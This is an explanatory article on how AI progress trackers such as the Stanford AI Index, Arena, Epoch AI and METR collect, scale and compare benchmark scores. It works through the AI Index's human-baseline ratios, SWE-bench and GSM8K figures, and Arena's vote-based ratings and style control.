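# The Stanford AI Index and other trackers of AI progress: how benchmark scores are collected, compared and used for forecasting

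## What benchmarks, leaderboards and progress trackers are

AI progress trackers are publications and websites that collect the test scores of AI systems over time and present them as charts and rankings. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, is one of the oldest. The website Arena ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes, and the research organisations Epoch AI and METR each publish a measure of how fast the leading models improve. Forecasters, journalists and governments rely on the results. Benchmarks also have a legal role under the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission researchers Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect them to be central to deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarking.

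The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. A bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface that held the surveyor's levelling rod and served as the reference point for measuring heights.

### A benchmark and its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires that a community of researchers adopt the test as its shared way of comparing methods.

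PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, is a simple example. Each item pairs a research question with the abstract of a scientific article, and the system must answer yes, no or maybe. One question is "Do mitochondria play a role in remodeling lace plant leaves during programmed cell death?" The ranking uses 500 questions for which experts supplied the correct answers (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*). The score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the system agrees with the experts, so 400 matches give 80%. Random guessing would get about 33%, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero.

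Nobody cares about those 500 questions for their own sake. The score stands in for performance on all questions of the same kind, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when that step is sound. They write the measured error of a model f as

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, xᵢ a question, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. On PubMedQA the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a system with 80% accuracy has an error of 0.20. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average over the whole population from which the questions came. The measured error is a good estimate of it if the test questions are independent of the model, if they are independent random draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. The last condition is easy to put in numbers. For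 a system whose true accuracy is 80%, the luck of the draw moves the score on 500 questions by up to about 3.5 points either way in 19 cases out of 20. A gap of one or two points between neighbours in a ranking may therefore mean nothing.

Scoring is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. A sentence can be translated well in many ways, and human judges are expensive, so researchers often use BLEU, a formula that compares a system's output with professional translations. A high BLEU score is evidence of a good translation only to the extent that BLEU scores match human judgements.

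### Leaderboards, human baselines and what distorts them

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by people's votes. Freiesleben and Zezulka count it as part of the benchmark itself, along with the problem, the data and the metric. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, which systems must identify. A public leaderboard still tracks the results, although the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy.

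At that level, a new method can correct at most 13 errors in 10,000 images. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Newer benchmarks use harder questions to delay saturation, with limited success. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts.

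A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people reached on a benchmark, used as a reference line. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, people scored 90.1% and the best model in the same report scored 50.1%. A human baseline can be well below the maximum score, so reaching it is different from saturating the benchmark, though Sayed and Schuldt use one word for both. The baseline also depends heavily on who was tested. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, an early progress page, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) used separate labels for tasks that most capable humans can do and tasks that only the very best humans or human organisations can do. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

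Scores also depend on the conditions of the test, including the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and budget used to run a model on a benchmark. In old Atari video games, a popular test in the 2010s, a small difference in the set-up produced two kinds of score. Some researchers made the program begin each game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. Others started it from a position in one of 100 games played by human experts. Eckersley and Nasser labelled each result with its starting rule because the two kinds of score were not directly comparable.

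With today's models, differences in test conditions are larger and often harder to see. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. A rival with a smaller budget would have been tested under different conditions. Stanford HAI notes that nonstandard prompting makes model comparisons unreliable, and that outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

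Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. If someone posts the PubMedQA test questions and answers on a web page, and a developer later collects that page as training text, the model may reproduce the answer about lace plants without using the abstract. Its score will then overstate its ability on new questions. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened because developers seldom publish their training data. In 2025, critics alleged that Meta may have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark test data and had used special variants to climb leaderboards. Meta disputed both claims.

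One defence is to keep the questions secret or replace them regularly. MedHELM, a medical leaderboard from Stanford, combines 35 benchmarks, of which 14 are private and another 7 require approval for access. When questions are secret, other researchers cannot inspect them or repeat the whole test.

### Four ways of tracking progress

The easiest method is to compile scores that others have reported. The AI Index mostly does this, and its 2026 edition plots eleven benchmarks against their human baselines on one chart that starts in 2012. No single laboratory could have rerun all those systems, many of which are no longer available. The drawback is that each score on such a chart was produced with its own harness, so the reader usually cannot tell how much of a jump came from a better model rather than a more generous set-up.

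A tracker can instead re-run all models under one harness. The Open LLM Leaderboard did this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Every model got the same questions in the same order. Such comparisons are cleaner, but the organiser must pay for the computing and have access to the models. HELM, another Stanford project, covers a wider range of models by choosing them itself, including those of the major companies. Sayed and Schuldt object that a leaderboard closed to public submissions makes it hard for small laboratories to win recognition.

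Arena uses human votes instead of answer keys. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena uses many such votes to compute a rating for each model, similar to the ratings of chess players. Because the questions are new and come from real users, saturation and simple contamination are less of a problem than on a fixed test. But visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and they may have no way to check whether it is correct.

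The remaining approach combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together. Two pupils who sat different exams can still get comparable marks if enough other pupils sat both. Similarly, a model can be placed on the scale without having taken every benchmark, and the scale can continue when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one. METR also places models on a single scale, measured in time. A model's score is the length of task, in minutes or hours of human work, that it completes with a stated probability.

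These methods rely on one another's results. For instance, the AI Index reprints Arena's ratings to measure the gap between American and Chinese models, so any flaw in Arena's voting also affects the yearly report and the speeches and articles that quote it.

### From shared test sets to public trackers

Computing had benchmarks before AI did. Buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which to buy, and by 1976 the practice was fairly common. An isolated early example in AI came from Bill Highleyman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on recognising handwriting in 1959 and shared the dataset with other researchers by mail.

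The lasting change came from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had paid for much early AI work. Many researchers had promised translation or object recognition within months or years. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After the results disappointed and funding was cut, DARPA needed a way to tell whether a project was making progress. In the 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which all teams work on the same narrow problem with the same public data and an evaluator scores them on data they have not seen. Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA were its main promoters in speech recognition and machine translation. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Wayne restarted American funding by stressing evaluation, and that no other kind of programme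 could have been funded at the time.

Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, written for the National Bureau of Standards, set out how to test speech recognisers on both recorded speech and "live talkers". Around the same period, a DARPA programme produced TIMIT, an influential speech benchmark, and the graduate student David Aha put a collection of machine learning datasets online for anyone to download. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers had long divided data into a training part and a test part, but the repeated use of the same public test by a whole field was new. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later.

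Statisticians had good reason to worry about this habit. When thousands of people try their ideas on one public test set, some will succeed by fitting its quirks, so the textbook advice was to lock the test set away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," but they worked better in practice than theory gave reason to expect. The great success was ImageNet, a set of more than 14 million images that Fei-Fei Li and collaborators created in 2009, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*. The annual contest built on it ran from 2010 to 2017 and became the showcase for deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In 2019, Church and Hestness feared that the research literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard" where numbers counted instead of insight.

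By 2017, hundreds of results were scattered across papers, blogs and hobbyists' web pages, and several people tried to gather them that year. Eckersley and Nasser built a page for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation. They merged existing collections on computer vision, speech recognition, chess and other fields, and listed metrics for each problem and dated measurements for each metric. EFF's motive was as much political as scientific, since it wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need attention on legal, political and safety grounds. The page received no updates after 2017.

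Stanford News (2017) announced the AI Index on 30 November 2017, and the project lasted. Its funders included Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao, and EFF supplied some of its data. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture investment, from technical performance, and discussed how hard it is to compare machines with people.

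Papers with Code, a community site launched in 2018, collected benchmark results continuously. It linked papers to their code, automatically extracted the papers' result tables and ranked the results by task. Robert Stojnic, one of its creators, said it covered more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. The site closed in July 2025. Coursera says the data remains publicly available, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables and task-level leaderboards among the material that is not fully recoverable.

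Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, built a replacement for Papers with Code. The first version was narrower because it required models to be publicly available on the company's own platform, whereas Papers with Code had accepted results from anywhere. A fuller relaunch followed in 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) describes leaderboards that can show several metrics at once, such as a speech recogniser's error rate and speed, and accept blog posts and code repositories as sources. Even so, anyone drawing a long trend line today depends partly on which old tables somebody saved.

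### Two questions about any score

Fair comparison between systems is the first thing to check in a tracker's scores. It depends on the harness, contamination, the number and quality of the questions, and whether developers choose which results to publish. A tracker can address much of this by running its own tests and publishing the details.

The second question is whether a trend in scores predicts anything outside the test, which careful testing alone cannot establish. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a formula borrowed from the theory of psychological tests, M(F) ∧ A → I: measurements of a set of models F support an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. For example, better scores on ImageNet show general progress in image classification only if the gains carry over to other collections of images and if sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories fairly represents image classification.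 In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as whether a model will do a day's paid work to a client's satisfaction. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that few people can solve, while the best model on ClockBench misread about half the clocks.

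## The Stanford AI Index: how an annual review compiles its scores

The AI Index gathers test scores that other organisations produce and publishes them once a year. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that began in December 2014 and is due to assess the field and its effects on people periodically for a century. AI100's first report appeared in September 2016 and examined eight areas of city life that AI was already changing, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Index covers similar ground with yearly figures. Its ninth edition, published in April 2026, has nine chapters, from research and development to public opinion. Benchmark scores fill most of the second chapter, on technical performance.

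Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee of eighteen members, most of them academics. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International chair the committee. Four members also hold posts at companies that build AI models: Jack Clark at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs. The data suppliers include Epoch AI, LinkedIn and the consultancy McKinsey. Stanford HAI calls the project independent, and the report is edited at a university, but Anthropic's and Google's models appear throughout the technical chapter, so the source of their scores matters.

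Stanford HAI says governments, research institutions and companies around the world rely on the report. Journalists and academics also cite it. For example, United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* recommends it as "widely considered the most comprehensive, independent snapshot" of AI. Few of these readers will check its numbers against the original sources.

### How a score gets in

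The Index team copies its benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. According to the appendix, the team assumes that company-reported scores "are accurate and factual". The scores date from early 2026, and the editors warn that newer models may have beaten them.

The assumption matters more for some charts than for others. The scores for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, come from Epoch AI, and those for the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 come from the leaderboard of its organiser, ARC Prize. But the scores in the chapter's timeline of model releases resemble those in launch announcements. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix, shows how large the difference can be. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper about making the benchmark's checks stricter, also lists the ordinary scores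 of many models under one minimal harness, which lets them work only through a command line. Four of those models also have a score in the Index's timeline.

| Model | Index's release timeline | One minimal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 53.6% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but every score is between 6 and 11 points lower in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5.1 by less than a point in the timeline and by 4.6 points under the common harness. Test settings account for some of these differences. The minimal harness ran the two GPT models at medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered their scores by a few points, and it used a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro than the timeline did.

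Stanford HAI applied a stricter rule to its main SWE-bench chart, including only results from one standard agent program so that differences would reflect the models themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 71.4% on that chart and more than 77% in the same chapter's timeline. Both numbers are legitimate, but a journalist could quote either as "the AI Index score".

Compiling by hand also produces small errors. For ClockBench, the clock-reading test, the chapter's opening summary gives the best model's score as 50.1%, while the detailed section gives 50.6%. The human score is 90.1% in the text and 90.7% on the chart. A half-point difference doesn't matter here, but it could reorder the leading models on several of the chapter's other charts.

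### Dividing by the human baseline

Raw scores on different benchmarks do not share a scale, so 66% on one test may be a better result than 88% on another. To put eleven benchmarks on one chart, the Index team takes the best score that any model reached in a given year and expresses it as a percentage of the human baseline:

V = 100 × (best model score of the year) ÷ (human baseline)

A value of 105% means that the model scored 5% higher than the people. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the best score in 2025 was 93.0%, and the experts who validated the questions scored 81.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 115% of the human baseline. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, tables and charts, the best model scored 88.2% and the best human expert 88.6%, which gives 99.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader in February 2026, got the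 88.2%. Among models from 2025, the best is Gemini 3 Flash with 87.6%, which lowers the value to 98.9%.

The table applies the same formula to three more benchmarks in the chapter. Two of them, LongBench v2 and Video-MMMU, are not on the human-performance chart.

| Benchmark | Best model | Human baseline | Who set the baseline | Model as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.0% | 81.2% | Expert validators | 115% |
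| LongBench v2 (very long documents) | 57.7% | 53.7% | Experts with a 15-minute limit | 107% |
| MMMU (text and images) | 88.2% | 88.6% | The best human expert | 99.6% |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | 66.3% | About 72% | Human users | About 92% |
| Video-MMMU (educational videos) | 66.0% | 74.4% | Human experts | 89% |

These baselines come from different kinds of people under different conditions. The GPQA baseline is based on a group of experts and the MMMU baseline on the single best expert, which explains part of the gap between 115% and 99.6%. The GPQA result would probably look less impressive against its best expert. On LongBench v2, the experts had 15 minutes to answer questions about texts that can be very long, and they might well have beaten the model if given several hours.

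Dividing by the human score also stretches each scale by a different amount, so a perfect score would be 123% on GPQA Diamond but only 113% on MMMU. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%, which the formula turns into 31% of human performance. Near the top of the scale, the ratio makes a large difference look small. The experts got 18.8% of the GPQA questions wrong and the best model got 7% wrong, so the model made well under half as many mistakes, although 115% looks like a modest lead.

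An AI system can score close to the human baseline and still fail often. On OSWorld, the best agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) completes about 66% of tasks and fails about one in three. People fail more than one in four, so the agent is at roughly 92% of the human baseline. Anyone planning to hand over office work needs the raw score, while a historian comparing AI with people may prefer the ratio.

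The slope of a line also depends heavily on how hard the designers made the test and when they released it. Designers usually build a new benchmark from tasks that current models fail, so its line starts low and has room to climb. Old benchmarks flatten as they approach their maximum. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.7% in late 2024, so the gain for 2025 was only 5.3 points. The first takeaway in the Stanford HAI report is that AI capability "is accelerating". This chart can't confirm or refute that, because acceleration would have to show up on one constant scale.

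### "From 60% to near 100%"

Stanford HAI bases the takeaway partly on SWE-bench Verified, where it says performance rose in a single year "from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The project's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives the rise from 60% to near 100% without mentioning the human baseline. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) that performance had jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Most people would conclude from these versions that AI now solves almost every task in the benchmark.

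The same chapter of the Index contradicts that reading. In its SWE-bench chart, the leader in February 2026, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 76.8%, or 384 of 500 tasks.

The two figures can both be correct only if the human baseline is far below 100%. Neither the chapter's SWE-bench section nor the note on scaling gives that baseline, so a reader without the Index's separately published chart data has to work it out. Stanford HAI states that models were still below the human baseline and that the scaled value for 2025 was close to 100%, so the baseline must have been slightly higher than the year's best score. That score was about 77% on the standard agent program. If the team used developers' own reports instead, it was nearer 80%, the level that top systems were reporting according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The human baseline was therefore probably between 77% and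 82%.

The headline's starting point of 60% in 2024 is harder to explain. With a baseline in that range, it corresponds to a raw score between 46% and 49%, but the Index's 2025 edition gave 71.7% as the best raw score of 2024. Divided by the same baseline, 71.7% becomes roughly 90%, which would remove most of the year's rise. The discrepancy may come from a change of source, since 71.7% was OpenAI's own figure for o3 and the 2026 chart uses the standard program. *SWE-ABS* lists 58.4% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.

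| Measure | Best of 2024 | Best of 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index headline, as a share of the human baseline | About 60% | Close to 100% | About 40 points |
| Raw scores from developers | 71.7% | Near 80% | About 8 points |
| Raw scores under one minimal harness | 58.4% | 74.4% | 16 points |

All three rows show progress. The harness row is the cleanest comparison of models, though o3 is in its 2024 column only because OpenAI announced the model in December 2024. The public did not get access until 2025. The headline gain of 40 points is more than twice the gain in the harness row.

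Dividing a score by a human baseline need not mislead readers if the baseline is reported beside the result, because they can then recover the original score. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this. Maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified judged AI-written repairs, along with 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written repairs. METR used that figure as the human baseline, so a model with an approval rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

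Other scores in the Index also change meaning when they are summarized for the public. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary for general readers, presents the rise in Terminal-Bench scores from 20% to 77.3% as a rise in agents' success rate on "real-world tasks", a much broader claim than command-line exercises can support.

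### "Error rates up to 42%"

In another of the chapter's highlights, Stanford HAI warns of error rates of up to 42% on widely used evaluations, citing a review that it says found invalid-question rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. The review does not support the 42% figure for GSM8K, which would make years of published scores close to worthless if it were true.

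The review is Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Checking every question of a large benchmark by hand costs too much, so the team looked for a way to find the suspicious ones. For GSM8K it took the answers of 90 models to 997 questions and wrote them as a grid, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. It then assumed that a single ability drives all the results. In the simplest version of item response theory, the Rasch model, this means

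P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If this formula holds, every question should reward ability. Models that get one question right should also tend to get any other question right. A question with the opposite pattern, on which strong models fail and weak ones succeed, probably has something wrong with it.

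One flagged question asks how much Peter paid for 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that followed the question's price format were marked wrong. In another question, four girls raised a total of $2,180, but the answer key gives $2,280. A third describes a car that loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year", and its key subtracts 21% of the original price every year instead of 21% of the remaining value.

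For each of nine benchmarks, experts then read the 50 questions that the statistics had ranked as most suspicious. Precision@50 is the share of those 50 that turned out to be invalid. On GSM8K, 42 of the 50 were invalid, or 84%. The original chart prints the count beside each bar, and its caption explains that one question corresponds to 2%. Stanford HAI's version keeps the label "Precision@50" on the axis but adds percent signs to the counts: 2%, 6%, 9%, 23%, 26%, 31% and 42%. Three of these are impossible as shares of 50 questions, since 9% of 50, for example, would be four and a half questions. The same paragraph of the Index also reports that the method reached "up to 84% precision", so the Index gives the GSM8K result as both 42% and 84%.

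The 42 therefore applies only to questions selected as suspect and is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Earlier annotators had marked 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, or 8.8%. The expert in the new study found 16 more, for a total of 104, or about 10%. These numbers are not settled, because Truong and colleagues put the share at about 5% in their introduction. The team's summary, Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, attaches the 5% to the same 88 questions. The institute's news story, Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, gives the share as up to one question in twenty.

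The figure is higher if it includes the grader's mistakes. When a person checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a fault, but in 28 of those the fault was that the automatic grader rejected a correct answer. Researchers can fix the grader without changing the questions, and a different grader may not have the problem.

The same misreading affects the rest of the chart. The "2%" for MMLU's school mathematics questions is a count of two invalid questions among 50 suspect ones. Readers also can't compare the bars as error rates, because the benchmarks vary so much in size. Fifty questions are about a fifth of the 252 in MMLU's clinical knowledge set but less than 1% of the 5,693 in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. The error got through even though Sanmi Koyejo, a senior author of the paper, is among the people thanked in the Index for help with the chapter.

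The true error rates are still high enough to distort a ranking. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last on the original GSM8K, but second from the top after the invalid questions were removed. Only about one question in eleven was invalid, but the leading models are nearly tied on this benchmark. The method for finding invalid questions needs results from many dissimilar models, and fewer than a hundred are available, many of them trained on similar data. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method also misses some invalid questions, because strong models still do better on them than weak ones.

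### The weaknesses that the Index reports

Stanford HAI devotes a separate discussion in the 2026 chapter to problems with its source data. Besides contamination and unreliable developer scores, it reports that audits found many popular benchmarks lacked adequate documentation, tests of statistical significance and scripts that would let others repeat the results. It also acknowledges that strong scores often do not carry over to practical use.

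The AI Index describes how replacing MMLU, a saturated benchmark, with MMLU-Pro made models easier to tell apart. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question and puts more weight on reasoning. Scores fell by between 16% and 33%, and the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, widened from 1% to 9%. Rewording the prompt shifted MMLU scores by 4% to 5%, more than the 1% gap it showed between those two models, but shifts MMLU-Pro scores by only about 2%. But MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, and by early 2026 its fifteen best models all scored above 87%, within about four points of one another.

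Benchmarks have been proposed for robots, groups of agents and people working with AI, but few are established. Physical tasks are hard to standardise because the surroundings and hardware vary. Stanford HAI also reports a proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly, since many people use AI this way at work. Others have proposed supervised exams with new questions and delayed publication of results. The chapter's charts still mainly show results for models tested alone.

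The largest gap concerns effects on society, where the Index relies on *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report on each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). A sentence like "our model can exhibit bias" earned a 1.

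Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64, but the two averages are not quite comparable. Developers got a zero for every subject they left out, whereas the team found outside studies by searching for those subjects, so the studies were in the sample because they had something to report. This does not affect the decline within developers' own reporting. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven models from the third quarter of 2025. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its most recent one.

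Interviews with people at ten developers suggest some reasons. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies preferred to report nothing. Another said developers often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or if regulation requires them. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, about which outsiders have little information. Reuel and colleagues note that they scored only whether and how fully something was reported, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could still earn a 3. Ten interviews are also too few to represent the industry, and some of the team had worked on models in the sample.

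Nearly all leading developers publish capability scores, according to Stanford HAI, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains patchy. An annual review cannot fill this gap by compiling more carefully, because the missing measurements either do not exist or remain inside the companies. Readers could easily mistake the larger amount of data on capabilities for a judgement that capabilities matter more.

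### Other annual reviews and the cost of a yearly date

The State of AI Report, another widely read review, is a long set of slides about research, industry and politics that the investor Nathan Benaich has published every year since 2018. Its authors choose what they consider important instead of following the same measures from year to year, so it does not provide a consistent series of scores. They also make predictions for the next twelve months and mark their earlier ones as right or wrong, which the Index does not do. Readers can use these results to check the authors' judgement.

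The other is a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, a year after the first. Each section lists what has changed since the previous edition, the main difficulties for policymakers and the gaps in the evidence, so claims appear alongside the doubts about them. The Index puts its warnings about benchmarks in a separate subsection, so a chart copied into a presentation appears without them. The safety report is less useful to anyone who wants numbers, because a finding such as that agents have improved but remain prone to basic errors can't be plotted on a trend line.

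All of these reviews go out of date quickly. The Index's SWE-bench chart, with a top score of 76.8%, shows results as of February 2026, so it was about two months old on publication. By August, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, listed 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. The developer reported these scores, while the Index's come from the standard harness, so the real gain is smaller than 18 points. But on the earlier evidence a harness accounts for about 6 to 11 points, so the best model in August was clearly ahead of any in the Index. A reader who opened the Index in December 2026 would still see 76.8% as the best score.

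With one point per year, readers also can't see when the progress happened. In the dated list in *SWE-ABS*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the lead with 70.6% at the end of September 2025, and Claude 4.5 Opus held it with 74.4% in late November under the same harness. The best score rose by almost four points in under two months, but an annual chart shows only the later score for 2025. For most of the recent benchmarks, a forecaster fitting a curve to annual points has only two or three of them, too few to tell steady growth from a single jump.

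Because the Index comes out once a year, it can highlight a benchmark that part of the industry has already abandoned. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of problems with the benchmark. Two months later, the first takeaway in the Index's new edition included the rise in scores on that benchmark.

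## Arena: a leaderboard made from people's votes

The AI Index measures the gap between American and Chinese models in Arena points, which are based on website visitors' votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. According to Stanford HAI, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026 (1,503 to 1,464), or 2.7%, and the gap "has effectively closed".

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then Arena, and is now a company. In June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It has added leaderboards for images, video, web search and programming, but people still usually use "the Arena ranking" to mean the original leaderboard, for text chat.

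### From a vote to a rating

A visitor can vote for one of the two answers or declare a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model's answers revealed its identity, because voters are not supposed to know which models they are judging.

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would come out too high. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives every model one rating R and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

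P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 in the rating formula is a convention from chess. Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 200-point lead means 76%. Arena's software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If model A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C, the software rates A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It therefore predicts that A would get 76% against C, even if the two have never been compared.

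That prediction is reliable only if voters keep asking similar questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left the site in 2023 keeps a rating earned mostly on English prompts. In one of the paper's simulations, four models competed while the mix of tasks changed, and removing one model halfway through changed the final order. The Index's Arena charts start in May 2023 and plot long-retired models alongside current ones, so small differences between distant years are unreliable.

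Ratings also have a random error that depends on the number of votes. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured rating and the true one) is about 11 points, so the true rating lies within about 22 points of the published one in 19 cases out of 20. Arena publishes these margins and treats models as tied when the margins overlap.

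### What style control corrects

In August 2024 OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and many users found that hard to believe. The organisers, then a group called LMSYS, suspected that voters were rewarding long and neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added style to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

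Here β is a model's strength before conversion to points (one unit equals about 174 points), and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so a 20-word difference counts for a lot between very short answers and for almost nothing between long ones. The regression estimates the γ terms, which show how much each feature sways voters, together with the models' strengths. What remains in β is the strength a model would have if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting.

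Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the length measure has a standard deviation of one, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points. The ranking changed accordingly.

| Model (August 2024) | Rank by votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
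| GPT-4o (May version) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control can also overcorrect. When a reasoning question needs a long explanation, the adjustment can take away some of the credit the explanation deserved. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and could not account for such cases, and planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. The organisers later examined whether an emotional tone raises a model's ranking.

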